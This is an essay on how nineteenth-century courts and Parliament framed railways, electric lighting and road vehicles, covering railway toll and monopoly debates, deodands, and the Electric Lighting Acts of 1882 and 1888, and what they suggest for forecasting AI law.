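# How well lawyers understood railways, electricity, cars and the early internet as they spread, and what that says about forecasting AI law

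## The question, the four technologies and how to judge an early legal view

When a new technology spreads, courts and legislatures have to decide what it counts as in law, mostly using rules older than the technology. The Dorchester Civic Society's *Dorchester time* describes a defendant at the English town's assizes who lost by default because the courtroom clock kept the railways' Greenwich time and reached ten before the town clock did. It took an appeal in 1858 to reopen the case. A Massachusetts court had an easier question in 2001, which was whether a name typed at the end of an email counted as a signature. Earlier cases had accepted a typed name on a telegram as a signature, so the court treated the email the same way.

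How well did lawyers understand railways, electricity, cars and the internet while these were still spreading? Judges and legislators are now deciding how the law should classify artificial intelligence, and the older technologies are the nearest thing to a track record for forecasting their decisions.

Opinions of that record differ. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1927 that law had adjusted to industry only "piecemeal and haltingly, with great lag" (quoted in Novak, 2022, *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law*). The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, thinks the idea that law is losing a race against technology is exaggerated. She cites the email case as an example of how often old law copes, and adds that nobody asks for new traffic rules just because cars have electric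 windows. She also doubts that legislators would gain much by paying for predictions of technology. Mandel (2007), in *History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology*, warns that existing legal categories may stop applying and that even the types of dispute can be unforeseeable. If Mandel is right on the second point, forecasts of AI's place in law are weak even when the forecasters are able.

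### How the four technologies spread

Coal carts ran on wooden track near Newcastle in 1676 (Bennett Moses, *Recurring Dilemmas*, 2007). Public railways came in the 1820s and 1830s, and by 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of line. The adoption of Greenwich time is an indirect measure of the railways' reach. By 1855, 98% of towns and cities had reportedly adopted it (Sidmouth Herald, *Keeping in time with the rest of the country*). Road travellers had never needed it because they could adjust a watch by a few minutes on the way (Science Museum Group, *Clock dial marked 'Potter, Railway Time', 1840-1880*).

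The electric telegraph spread alongside the railways from the 1840s, and the telephone followed in 1876. Power stations began selling current to the public in the early 1880s, but only about a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, and about two thirds in 1930. Cars spread faster. Americans owned some 8,000 of them in 1900 and about 8 million in 1920. In *Hands Off the Wheel*, Pearl (2019) calls this change from horses surprisingly rapid, and she found that no legal scholar had examined it at any length. The internet spread faster still, from about one American adult in seven in 1995 to about half by 2000.

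The first lawyers to rule on a technology may see a version of it that hardly resembles what it becomes. In *Keppell v Bailey* (1834), an English court had to decide whether a promise to use a particular railway and pay its toll was a property right, which would survive a change of owner, or only a contract. The court held that it was only a contract. Bennett Moses points out that such cases arose well before railways regularly carried passengers and goods.

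### How law meets a new technology

A legislature can write a rule for a new technology. The UK Parliament's *Statutes (Definition of Time) Act, 1880*, a short example, provided that a time in any Act, deed or other legal instrument meant Greenwich mean time in Great Britain and Dublin mean time in Ireland, unless the document stated otherwise. According to Novak's reconstruction of his work, the historian Willard Hurst thought that machines increasingly created problems that called for statutes and public spending, where judge-made law had once been enough.

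When a passenger breaks a leg or a merchant loses money on a garbled message, the court must rule with the law it has and cannot wait for a statute. In his nineteenth-century treatise on contracts, under the heading *The Legal Character Of A Company Working A Telegraph*, Parsons calls it natural and reasonable to connect a new kind of contract with some established class, since then "new law is not wanted". The result is a framing, meaning a statement of what a new technology is in law, usually made by likening it to something the law already covers. Early legislators, for example, treated railways as public roads. A framing answers a classification question, such as whether electricity is a "thing" that someone can steal. Most rulings on such questions leave little trace. Reported cases, meaning those printed in the law reports, usually come from appeals, so they are a small and unusual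 part of all disputes.

Lawyers' books come third, and often appear late. A treatise sets out the law on one subject for practising lawyers. Scott and Jarnagin, in *A Treatise upon the Law of Telegraphs* (1868), explained that judges already disagreed on important questions and that the cases were scattered through more series of reports than most lawyers owned. They believed they had no predecessor, and looked for answers in "the analogies of legal principles already established". They also predicted in their preface that the world's postal systems would adopt the telegraph, calling this "only a question of time". Britain's Post Office took over the inland telegraphs in 1870. The postal system in the United States never did the same, apart from a year of control around the end of the First World War.

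Much of the early law concerns who pays when something goes wrong. Under negligence, people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful. A common carrier is a business that must carry for everyone who pays, and it is liable for lost goods almost regardless of fault. *The Law of Telegraphs and Telegrams*, an article in the *American Law Register* for February 1865, attributes this strictness to the public nature of the business and to the fact that customers hand over their property without reserve.

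These categories were less settled than they look. The casebook chapter *Liability for Unintentional Harms* dates modern accident law, and the first treatises on it, only to the middle of the nineteenth century. Gifford (2018) argues in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that the much more severe injuries caused by locomotives and other powerful machines prompted American courts to replace strict liability with negligence. If he is right, the railway was changing the legal categories while lawyers were still deciding where it fit.

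### Analogies of form and of function

Two things can be compared by how they look or physically work, which is an analogy of form, or by whether the reason for a legal rule applies to both, which is an analogy of function. The 1865 article presents both kinds of argument about whether a telegraph company is a common carrier. The argument from form is that a common carrier takes possession of goods and a telegraph company takes possession of nothing, so it is not a carrier. The argument from function is that the company must transmit information, which people buy and sell, for all comers. A person who carried letters for the public would plainly be a common carrier if no postal laws stood in the way, and a letter is only a vehicle for the information in it, so leaving out the paper should not change the duty. The article still urges care with such reasoning and cites the judge Lord Mansfield's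 maxim that no like thing is the same thing.

The bicycle shows what can go wrong with either kind. In *Taylor v Goodwin* (1879), a cyclist appealed against a conviction for furious driving. The defence argued that the Act meant carriages drawn by animals, that nobody "drives" a bicycle, and that if wheels were enough, wheeled skates would be carriages too. The judges looked at the Act's purpose instead. According to The Spectator's report that week, they held that Parliament had meant to cover any vehicle that could do the mischief in question, even one nobody had yet invented.

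That did not make a bicycle a carriage for every purpose. A year later, in *Williams v Ellis*, a court held that a cyclist did not have to pay the carriage toll on a turnpike road, because the local Act defined carriages more narrowly. In *Cannan v Earl of Abingdon* (1900), another court, applying a different Act, let the owner of a toll bridge over the Thames charge for a bicycle. Whether a bicycle is a carriage therefore depends on the rule being applied, and the same is true of any new machine. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues that, for liability, a driverless car is most like a horse because both perceive and interpret their surroundings, but that comparison would be useless for a parking rule.

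### Four kinds of legal problem

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that new technology causes into four kinds. The most visible is a need for special laws, as with railway safety. Only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890 had train brakes, and about a third had automatic couplers. The next year, President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that consistent use of such devices would greatly reduce deaths among railway workers. Congress made safety equipment compulsory in 1893.

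A less obvious problem is uncertainty about whether an old rule covers a new technology. The American federal rules of the 1930s listed what one side in a lawsuit must show the other: documents, books, photographs and other tangible things. It was unclear whether this included computer data until a 1970 amendment named such data.

A rule can be clear but cover too much or too little. Common carriers normally had to deliver goods to the recipient's premises. This rule covered too much, because it suited carts but was unworkable for trains on fixed track. An exception in the law of evidence covered too little. It admitted a business record without testimony from its author only if the record was the original entry or first permanent copy. Computers constantly update their files and discard the original, so ordinary printouts did not qualify until many courts changed the exception.

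Finally, a rule can become obsolete because the facts behind it have changed. To protect grazing on the open range, some American states let farmers claim compensation for damage by cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers enclosed their land, and these laws no longer kept the range open.

People claim that something is obsolete more often than they prove it. In the High Court case *Cooper v Ludgate House Ltd* (2025), a London developer argued that the standard way of measuring lost daylight was outdated compared with newer software. The standard method is based on the patch of sky visible from inside a room. But the judge concluded that a surveyor who used only the old method would not be failing in their duty, according to the Solicitors Journal's *New light on nuisance*.

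Careful drafting can prevent some of these problems. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a park that bans vehicles, where it is unclear whether the ban covers roller skates. A lawmaker can settle that in advance with a definition. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann held that some vagueness survives any drafting, because a case can always arise that the words do not settle. Bennett Moses places unforeseen technology in this second category. The distinction helps in judging whether lawmakers were at fault for a gap, since a legislator in 1840 would have been careless to overlook locomotives but not aircraft.

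### Judging an early view

To judge a framing fairly, the report should record who held it and when, what it implied for the people in dispute, and whether it still decided cases thirty years later, or still does today if it is younger than that. It should also record the correction, meaning the statute or later ruling that replaced the framing, and how many years that took. In *Curtis v March* (1858), the Dorchester appeal, the Court of Exchequer held that a stated hour meant the local hour, which gave the absent defendant a hearing. The Act of 1880 replaced that rule after 22 years, so it did not last thirty. The furious-driving decision lasted much longer, and judges relied on it 71 years later in *Corkery v Carpenter* (1950), a case under the Licensing Act 1872.

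Such a record measures durability, which is easy to confuse with grasp. By grasp I mean how well a lawyer understood the technology and its stakes, given what anyone could have known at the time. The Exchequer judges had a respectable grasp of their problem. They reasoned that anyone told a court would sit at ten would take that to mean ten by local time, which Dorchester's own town clock kept. Their rule fell because Parliament came to prefer one time for the whole country. Ignorance does not explain why Parliament took so long to act either. Emily Akkermans of Royal Museums Greenwich recounts that Henry Booth, a railway businessman, had petitioned it for uniform time in 1845, 35 years before the Act.

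Inertia can also preserve a rule after its reasons have gone. In *Farwell v Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842) the Massachusetts chief justice, Lemuel Shaw, held that railway workers accepted the dangers of the job, partly because leaving the risk with them would make everyone more careful. That was arguable at the time, but once power brakes and automatic couplers existed, the companies were better placed than the crews to prevent accidents. The defence still stood until the Act of 1893 took it away from companies that had not fitted the equipment. Even a good result can later be defended with a weaker argument. The 1950 judges did refer to public order on the highway, but they also reasoned that a bicycle is a carriage "because it carries". A wheelbarrow carries too, and the cyclist's lawyers had offered it in 1879 as an obvious example of something that was not a carriage.

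Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Because this bias makes lucky guesses look insightful and reasonable mistakes look stupid, the proper comparison for an early lawyer's view is what well-informed people were writing in the same years.

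## Parliamentary records: railways treated as public roads

A company that wanted to lay a railway across other people's land needed an Act of Parliament. Canals and turnpikes (toll roads) had needed Acts too, so the drafters of the first railway Acts had a pattern to copy. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, quoted in Granneman's *Railroads & tolls*, found that almost all early charters in England and the United States were written in the expectation that the railway company would own the track and charge carriers a toll to run their own wagons on it, without carrying anything itself.

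Parliament capped the toll but not what a carrier could charge customers. According to Bailey (2003), in *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain*, Parliament expected enough competition on each route to keep those charges down. It also gave railway companies their powers permanently, while the owners of other public works usually held theirs for 21 or 42 years. It apparently did so because it accepted that railway companies were risking too much money for a shorter term.

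### How the toll worked in 1821

The Stockton and Darlington Railway's Act of April 1821, transcribed as *An Act for making and maintaining a Railway or Tramroad* (2021), gave everyone "free Liberty" to run wagons on the line if they paid the toll. Wagons had to be built to the company's rules and carry the owner's name in white capitals at least three inches high. From November to February they could run only between seven in the morning and six in the evening, unless the company agreed otherwise.

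Suppose a carrier took 2 tons 6 hundredweight of coal 12 miles. Part of a quarter-ton counted as a whole quarter, so the company could charge for 2½ tons. At the maximum of 4 pence (4d) per ton per mile, the toll was 2½ × 12 × 4d = 120d, which is 10 shillings (10s), at 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound. Other loads of the same weight had different limits:

| Load | Highest toll per ton per mile | Highest toll for this trip |
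|---|---|---|
| Coal, stone, bricks, manure | 4d | 10s |
| Bar iron, timber, general merchandise | 6d | 15s |
| Coal for export by ship from Stockton | ½d | 1s 3d |

If the coal crossed the line's inclined planes, the company could add up to a shilling per ton, or 2s 6d here.

These sums paid for the track alone. The carrier supplied the wagon, horse and driver, and one who charged too much could expect a rival to undercut him. This was a sensible plan for horse-drawn traffic. The Act provided for passing places, and anyone who blocked the line and ignored a request to move faced a fine of up to five shillings an hour. A stopped wagon was a nuisance that a fine could deal with. The railway that lawmakers had in front of them in 1821 was a road with iron rails, and they understood it well.

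### Why it failed with locomotives

A locomotive cannot steer around a slower train, and it needs a long distance to stop. Someone therefore has to keep the trains on a track apart, with a timetable that every driver follows and signals for when a train runs late. In a February 1842 report, reprinted in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*, the government's Railway Department recorded 17 collisions between August 1840 and April 1841 in which a train or engine caught up with another on the same line, and five in the next nine months. It attributed the drop to better signals and tail-lamps, and to timetables that included goods trains. The department was praising its own advice, and the numbers are small, but the explanation is plausible. Most companies already ran the trains on their own lines by then, and independent drivers keeping their own hours would have made such collisions more likely.

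A rival carrier also needed things that the toll did not cover. In a passage that Bailey quotes, an 1839 House of Commons select committee pointed out that someone with only the right to put an engine on the line would have no practical way to get water for it or pick up passengers at a convenient station. The committee added that safety required "one system of management, under one superintending authority". It concluded that each company needed complete control of its line, even if that gave it a monopoly.

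Once the company was the only carrier, the cap on tolls gave customers little protection. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, has a calculation from July 1840 by an MP named Finch. On the London and Birmingham Railway, the toll for a passenger could not exceed 2d a mile, or 18s 8d for the 112 miles, but the fare was 30s. The other 11s 4d was for "locomotive power", which had no cap. Finch's advisers thought 2s 4d would be enough. Lord Granville Somerset replied that this charge also paid for stations and porters, so Finch probably overstated the profit. But another member, Henry Baring, confirmed that companies could charge whatever they liked for locomotive power.

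The courts did not help merchants either. A petition with 3,500 signatures, summarised in Hansard for 27 March 1839, complained that the London and Birmingham had told several carriers it had no means of conveying their goods, while it conveyed the goods of others. In January the Court of Queen's Bench had refused to order the company to take the carriers' goods, because the company's Act had no clause compelling it to. Acts of this kind gave carriers a right to use the track, but their drafters had not expected that carriers would also need a right to have the company convey their goods.

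The toll-road model failed for commercial as well as engineering reasons. Odlyzko cites evidence that companies wanted more control over prices. A company that acted as the carrier could vary its prices between customers far more freely than the tolls in its charter allowed.

### Morrison's warning in 1836

James Morrison, a draper and MP for Ipswich, raised the problem of railway monopoly in the Commons on 17 May 1836, before any long-distance line from London had opened. On a public road, he said in a speech recorded in Hansard, anyone who paid the toll could compete, so travellers gained at once from every improvement. He expected railways to be different because one route between any two towns is usually the best, and the first company would take it. If a second company threatened to build, the first could lower its charges until the threat passed, then raise them again. If the second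 company did build, the two would do better by agreeing on high charges than by competing.

Morrison cited London's water companies, which had competed fiercely and then divided the city into districts with one company each. He also cited the Loughborough Canal, where a share that had cost about £143 was selling for around £1,250 and paid £90 or £100 a year. Even where competition worked, he thought it wasteful, since it meant spending another five or six million pounds on a second line from London to Liverpool just to lower the charges on the first.

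Morrison also objected to fixing maximum tolls permanently. Parliament was setting them to suit the engines of the day, although everyone agreed that railways were in their infancy and the same work might soon cost half or a quarter as much. He asked MPs to imagine that their predecessors had fixed the charges on a railway between London and Manchester in 1770, when Lancashire had about 400,000 people and hardly any cotton trade. By 1836 it had more than 1.5 million people, and a railway still charging the 1770 tolls would have made enormous profits.

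These analogies were based on function. Railway customers, like water customers, depended on one supplier whose works were too expensive to duplicate. Water mains were therefore a better guide to railways than roads were, even though roads looked more like railways.

Morrison proposed that every new railway Act should either limit dividends or let Parliament revise the tolls every twenty years. He doubted the dividend limit would work, because a company could hide its profits. He mentioned the stronger terms for the railroad between Boston and Providence, which capped dividends at 10 per cent and let the state buy the line after twenty years, but he did not ask for public ownership.

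Most of those who replied to Morrison agreed with him about the problem. Lord Stanley said that railways "from their very nature, must always be a virtual monopoly", and the Chancellor of the Exchequer also called them monopolies. Thomas Gisborne thought Morrison underrated competition but accepted periodic revision. The main complaint was that the plan would treat new companies more harshly than those whose Acts had just passed. Morrison withdrew his motion and obtained leave to bring in a Bill instead.

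That June, according to The Spectator, the Lords adopted a proposal by the Duke of Wellington for the railway Bills then in progress. Each company would be subject to any Act regulating railway profits that Parliament passed within a year of the company's own Act. In July, according to Hansard, Sir Robert Peel presented a petition against Morrison's Bill from shareholders in the Birmingham and Derby Railway, and said that uncertainty about the Bill was causing some investors to sell. The Bill did not become law, and Parliament passed no general Act on profits within the year.

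### The committees and the Act of 1840

A committee in 1838 dealt mainly with carrying the mail. In April 1839, Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, moved for a select committee to conduct a wider inquiry. According to Hansard, his reason was that companies were asking for new powers, and Parliament should first find out how they were using the powers they already had.

*Regulation of Railways*, an October 1839 article in the Spectator, describes the committee's second report as a 600-page folio that settled very little. The committee admitted this and blamed the newness of railways, their rapid growth, "the variety of unexpected results", the large sums already invested and its own reluctance to interfere in haste. It wrote that it would be hard to decide how to protect the public from a "practical monopoly" until the main lines were complete.

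It did have evidence that this monopoly mattered. The Leeds and Selby company had raised its fares, lost about 12,000 passengers over a certain period, and made £1,300 more profit. Higher fares had the same result on the Manchester and Bolton line and on the Dundee and Newtyle. The companies gained by carrying fewer people, which refutes some witnesses' claim that the interests of a railway company and its passengers could never conflict. The size of the effect is unclear because the figures leave out how many passengers there had been before.

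The Spectator explained that travellers treated badly on the Wonder coach had been able to take the Tally-ho from London to Birmingham instead, but the railway had no such rival. The committee suggested a supervising board, though it wanted more inquiry before proposing one formally.

Parliament passed the Railway Regulation Act in August 1840. The Board of Trade could now inspect new lines before they opened, and it set up a Railway Department with a staff of three: an engineer, a lawyer and a statistician. Section 3 of the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act, 1840* also let it demand a table of each company's charges, with a fine of £20 a day for wilful refusal. The original Bill would have opened the companies' accounts as well, but Bailey reports that MPs criticised this heavily and reduced the returns to total traffic and accidents. Lord Seymour, who was in charge of the Bill,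 told Finch it was generally understood that it would cover what the public paid but not what the companies earned. Without figures for earnings, the government could not tell whether fares were excessive.

### Gladstone's Act of 1844

William Gladstone, by then President of the Board of Trade, asked for another committee early in 1844. Britain had slightly under 2,000 miles of railway, and promoters were applying to build another 800 or 900. He told the Commons, according to Hansard, that competing lines would often be "a mere multiplication of monopoly", because a few large companies could easily come to terms. Henry Labouchere, a former President of the Board, disagreed. He pointed out that the Southampton line was competing with the Great Western for parcels to Bath, and that charges had fallen.

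The committee proposed that the government should be able to revise a new line's fares, or buy the line, after fifteen years. The Bill also set the period at fifteen years and required one month's notice of purchase. The Act that Parliament passed on 9 August, printed in the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, set it at 21 years and required three months' notice. The Peel Web's *The Select Committee of 1844 on Railways* mistakenly presents the committee's resolutions as the Act itself.

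After 21 years, if a new company's profits had averaged at least 10 per cent of its paid-up capital over three years, the Treasury could set lower fares that it expected to bring profits down to 10 per cent. It had to make up any shortfall below that level while the new fares were in force. It could also buy the line, whatever the profits, for 25 times the average annual profits. A company with £1 million of paid-up capital and annual profits of £100,000, or 10 per cent, would cost £2.5 million, two and a half times what its shareholders had paid in. A company that earned less than 10 per cent could ask arbitrators for a higher price. The Massachusetts plan that Morrison had described would have paid shareholders only the face value of their shares, plus whatever was needed to bring past dividends up to 10 per cent.

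Two further clauses weakened the Act. Section 3 exempted every line authorised before 1844, including all the main lines then open. Under section 4, the Treasury could not give notice until Parliament had passed another Act to provide the money and settle the procedure. Neither power could be used on a line authorised in 1844 until the start of 1866, and no government ever used either.

Hansard records that the MP John Bright had opposed the Bill at its second reading. He said that only four of 70 railways paid 10 per cent and 59 paid 4 per cent or less. This was a fair reply to talk of huge profits, but a monopoly can overcharge and still earn little if its line was expensive to build. He argued more convincingly that a company close to the 10 per cent limit would have no reason to fit improved wheels if the savings only brought forward a cut in fares. He read the Bill as protecting fares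 from revision for just seven years and said that 15 or 21 years would remove the difficulty, and the Act gave 21.

### Deodands and the Acts of 1846

One part of the 1844 Act took effect quickly. It required new companies, and existing ones that sought further powers, to run at least one train each way every weekday with seats and shelter for third-class passengers, at no more than a penny a mile. Third-class travel could be dangerous as well as uncomfortable. On Christmas Eve 1841, nine people died when a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting. The company had put the third-class coaches near the engine, and the heavy goods behind crushed them.

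Their families had no right to compensation, because under English law a claim for negligence ended when the victim died. The inquest jury could, however, use the deodand, a medieval rule under which an object that had caused a death was forfeit to the Crown or to a local lord. The jury chose the object and set its value. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, describes a man who climbed a church in 1272, went into the belfry after two pigeons and fell to his death. The jury declared his ladder a deodand and valued it at sixpence.

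Deodands may have seemed to revive with the railways partly because people noticed them again. Historians once thought they had almost disappeared by then, but Kirton-Darling cites research that found valuable awards in the eighteenth century. Still, a locomotive was worth far more than a ladder, and juries used the rule to punish companies. The Sonning jury set the deodand at £1,000, against the coroner's wishes, and attached "great blame" to the company.

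Deodands were an unreliable penalty. *The Times* reported that the friends of each victim would receive £100, but the local lord of the manor replied that he might not be entitled to the money, and the company's accounts show no payment to him. In the early 1840s the Queen's Bench overturned a series of large deodands on technical grounds. It threw out one of £2,000 against a company that had kept on an employee with a record of serious offences, even though Thomas Wakley, a coroner and MP, had taken the Attorney-General's advice on it.

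Lord Campbell brought two Bills before the Lords in April 1846, one to abolish deodands and the other to let relatives claim compensation for a death. Hansard records him arguing that a man whose leg was broken through a railway company's negligence could sue, but nobody could sue if the negligence was worse and killed him. Lord Brougham attacked the traditional reason for this rule, that a life is too valuable to price. He said that because the law could not award an infinite sum, it awarded nothing.

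Campbell also told the Lords that relatives could receive no compensation under the existing law. They had no legal right to it, but some received money in practice. Kirton-Darling gives two examples from London in 1825. One widow received £50 for the coach and horses that had run over her husband. Another received £10 for a cask of ginger that her husband had been carrying when he fell down a hole. Campbell also quoted Wakley as having found no benefit in deodands, although Wakley's complaint was largely that the courts would not let them stand. Both Bills became law that summer. The second, the Fatal Accidents Act, gave families a right to sue in place of the jury's power to punish.

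The deaths that prompted all this were few relative to the traffic. The Railway Department counted 24 people killed in 1841 in accidents beyond the passengers' control, presumably including the nine at Sonning. Another 17 died through what the department called their own negligence or misconduct. It also listed 28 dead railway workers, but said this figure was incomplete because it had not asked companies to report accidents that did not endanger the public.

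### Interest or ignorance

Ignorance of the monopoly cannot explain the eight years between Morrison's speech and Gladstone's Act, because by May 1836 a minister and several leading MPs were calling railways monopolies in open debate. Morrison thought Parliament had lost that excuse much earlier. In *The Influence of English Railway Legislation on Trade and Industry* (1848), he excused Parliament for its first Acts, passed when few people believed that a long railway would work or pay, but not for its conduct after the Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830 and made money. That is severe, because one successful line did not prove that railways would replace the roads.

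Uncertainty about the remedy is a better defence, and the 1839 committee was probably sincere about it. But Morrison's plan suited people who could not predict what railways would become, because Parliament had only to keep the power to review the tolls in twenty years. The main risk of such a clause was that it might frighten investors, as the Birmingham and Derby petition claimed. Some MPs also thought that shareholders who had risked their money when others laughed at them deserved whatever they could earn. Others treated a railway's Act as a bargain that Parliament could not honourably change. Bailey quotes one of them, a director of the Great Western, who was still arguing this in 1870.

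Many of the people who made these arguments owned railway shares. John Easthope said in the 1840 debate that he did, and argued that this no more disqualified him than owning land disqualified a member from speaking on the corn laws. Self-interest fits the results fairly well, since the companies kept their accounts private in 1840 and existing lines escaped the Act of 1844. However, Gladstone's father had £213,000 in shares in 1843, many of them in railways. Campbell had heard that a single company could muster eighty votes in the Commons against his Bills, yet both passed within months. I think self-interest delayed the remedy more than ignorance did, mostly by making respectable arguments for caution more persuasive.

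A parliamentary debate can show that an argument was available by a certain date, but not how many of the silent members followed it. Morrison withdrew his motion without a vote, so there is no count of his supporters. Peel presented the shareholders' petition in 1836, but that did not commit him to agreeing with it. In 1844, as prime minister, he called the companies monopolists four times in one speech, by Bright's count. The text of Morrison's speech comes from a corrected edition that he published afterwards. In that version he said that Parliament had limited dividends "in a few instances". Twelve years later he wrote that it had done so in all the railway Acts from the beginning, which made the companies look worse.

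Statutes can also mislead. The Irish Statute Book's *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845*, a set of standard terms for future railways, still entitled "all companies and persons" to run their own engines on a line if they paid the toll and obeyed the company's regulations. Six years earlier, the select committee had explained why nobody could do so in practice. A historian who read only the statutes would think Parliament still expected railways to work like toll roads.

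## Early statutes and what followed: electric light and road locomotives

By 1882, MPs had heard decades of complaints about railway, gas and water companies, and they wanted stricter terms for the next industry. James Morrison had asked in 1836 for a power to revise railway tolls after twenty years. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 went further by letting a town buy out an electricity company after 21 years and pay nothing for its profits. Parliament doubled that period in 1888, after six years in which companies had built almost nothing under the Act. The Locomotive Acts of 1861, 1865 and 1878 took longer to correct. They set rules for heavy steam engines on roads and still applied when light petrol cars arrived in the 1890s. Critics have blamed these laws for Britain's slow start in electricity and cars.

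### Why Parliament treated electricity like gas

A company that supplies electricity to a whole district normally runs cables under the streets, as a gas company runs pipes, so it needs legal permission to dig. In 1879 a select committee advised that a private monopoly should last only as long as the company needed to earn its reward, after which the town could buy the plant "on easy terms" (quoted by Lord Sudeley in the Lords, according to Hansard). Joseph Chamberlain, the President of the Board of Trade, introduced a Bill on these lines in April 1882. As mayor of Birmingham in the 1870s, he had bought out the town's gas companies.

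According to Hansard, Chamberlain did not explain the Bill when it passed its second reading late at night on 17 April, but gave his reasons at a Saturday sitting on 15 July. He wanted nothing to obstruct the electric light, but he did not want another monopoly like those of the gas, water and telegraph companies, which the public could buy only "at a ruinous price".

This was an analogy of function, and a good one as far as monopoly went, because a rival to a gas or electricity company could compete only by digging up the same streets again. But the comparison fitted the electricity industry of 1882 less well than the industry it might become. Colonel Makins, an MP connected with the gas companies, pointed out that they had been building their business for forty years. Electricity companies had hardly any customers, and John Slagg, who supported the Bill, admitted that the scientific witnesses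 could not agree on what electric light cost.

The remedy came from section 43 of the *Tramways Act 1870*, which let a town buy a tramway after 21 years at the value of its track and plant, without "any allowance for past or future profits". Gas law limited dividends but gave towns no right to buy. Gordon, in *The State and Electrical Distribution*, a hostile account by a man in the industry, called the tramway clause a bad precedent. He argued that people would readily try a penny tram ride, but a householder had to pay for wiring and then pay more for electric light than for gas. The Tramways Act also barred towns from running the trams, so a company that lost its line could hope to lease it back, while an electricity company would lose its whole business.

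### Fifteen years or twenty-one

The government first proposed that towns could buy out electric light companies after seven years. The companies asked the select committee for 21, and the committee settled on 15. In the July debate, William Fowler objected that a town would buy a successful company and leave an unsuccessful one alone, which he called "heads I win, tails you lose". He had also noticed that shares in the Brush company, on which investors had paid £4 each, were selling for £28.

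J. K. Cross estimated that lighting one square mile would cost at least £200,000. He expected little profit for the first four or five years, and thought a company might have recovered half its money by the fifteenth. He proposed letting a town pay up to 25 per cent more than the plant was worth. Chamberlain replied that the town would pay a fair market price for the plant as lighting equipment, and that every manufacturer had to allow for wear. He also said that all the companies except Edison's were satisfied with 15 years.

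In the Lords on 3 August, the Marquess of Salisbury said that the companies would bear all the risks and the public would take all the profits. The Lord Chancellor answered that one company was planning as many as 95 applications. Hansard records that the Earl of Crawford then carried an amendment changing 15 years to 21.

When the Bill returned to the Commons on 14 August, Sir John Jenkins complained that the Board of Trade had given way to a single dissatisfied company while many members were out of town. Sir John Lubbock replied that the chairmen of the Hammond and Swan companies had objected to 15 years too. According to Hansard, Chamberlain told the House that he had changed his mind. The committee had expected trials in a street or a few houses, he said, but companies now seemed likely to spend hundreds of thousands of pounds on a single installation. He had made 21 years a maximum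 so that a town and a company could agree on less. The Commons accepted the change, and the Act, which also made it a crime to steal electricity, became law that month.

Cross's £200,000 illustrates why the date of purchase mattered so much. Suppose a company makes no profit for five years, then pays its shareholders 5 per cent, or £10,000, a year. If its used plant is worth £50,000 whenever the town buys it, the company must recover the other £150,000 from its profits before then.

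| Town can buy after | Years with profits | Needed each year to recover £150,000 | Total profit needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 2 | £75,000 | £85,000 (42.5% of capital) |
| 15 years | 10 | £15,000 | £25,000 (12.5%) |
| 21 years | 16 | £9,375 | £19,375 (9.7%) |
| 42 years | 37 | £4,054 | £14,054 (7.0%) |

Later spending had even less time to pay for itself. If the company bought new generators for £20,000 in year 16 of a 21-year term, and they were worth a quarter of that at the end, it would have to recover £3,000 a year for five years, on top of any dividend. An article in *The Times* that Gordon quotes predicted that companies near the end of their term would stop improving their methods. Companies could not simply raise prices to cover the cost, because their customers could go back to gas.

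### What had happened by 1888

According to Hansard, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons on 23 February 1888 that the Board had granted companies 59 provisional orders and five short-term licences. Local authorities had received 15 orders and two licences. The provisional orders gave long-term powers to supply a district with electricity. The Board knew of no one using any of these orders or licences. Hicks Beach declined to explain why within the limits of an answer to a parliamentary question.

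The 17 grants to local authorities suggest that the purchase clause was not solely to blame. The towns faced no risk of being bought out, yet they had done nothing either. Gordon argued that they were waiting for private investors to take the risks. Many also owned gasworks, which electric light would have harmed.

Lord Thurlow, who introduced a Bill to amend the Act, blamed the Act's restrictions. According to Hansard, he told the Lords in March that the United States had 120 electric light companies paying dividends of 6 to 14 per cent, and that the German and Austrian Empires had more than 600 companies. The government's spokesman was less sure of the cause, saying it might be the short term, the price of gas or the technical difficulty of supplying current. Another speaker, evidently Salisbury, by then prime minister, recalled that he had predicted the failure in 1882. But he also thought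 Parliament had made such bad bargains over gas and water that some caution about electricity had been reasonable.

The Act of 1888 extended the term from 21 years to 42. Kennedy and Delargy write in *The False Start* (2025) that a town would now have to buy a company as a going concern, which normally means paying for the business as well as the equipment. Gordon, who describes the clause in more detail, reports that the price still excluded goodwill and profits. The only change to the valuation was that the valuer had to consider that the plant was ready for immediate work.

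The new Act also made it harder to start supplying electricity, because a company now needed the local authority's consent unless the Board of Trade waived this requirement. Gordon found that in the 1890 session the Board granted no order without written consent. In Barrow-in-Furness, a company canvassed the town and found enough demand to justify a power station. The corporation, which owned the gasworks, objected that there was no demand, and the Board refused the order.

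### Did the Act hold back electric light?

The traditional argument is that investors stayed away because of the purchase clause and came back when Parliament relaxed it. Kennedy and Delargy studied how much electrical companies raised on British stock exchanges from 1880 to 1888 and what investors got back. They conclude that the Act discouraged investment, but that a share collapse in 1882 did more harm.

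The public put £2.2 million in cash into 39 electrical ventures in 1882. About half went to Anglo-American Brush, which held the British rights to an American system of street lighting, and to the firms that had bought local rights from it. In August, the month the Act became law, the directors of Brush paid out the cash from selling local rights as a special dividend, with a bonus for themselves. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans they had not disclosed. Shares on which investors had paid £8 were worth £1 by early 1884.

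The best evidence for this explanation is that equipment makers, which needed no powers under the Act, could not raise money either. Robert Hammond, whom Kennedy and Delargy consider arguably the most competent electrical engineer in Britain, had lit three towns on the south coast before the crash. Afterwards he found only small jobs and no new investors, and he wound up his company in 1885. The Act could still be partly to blame, since makers of generators also lose business when nobody is building power stations.

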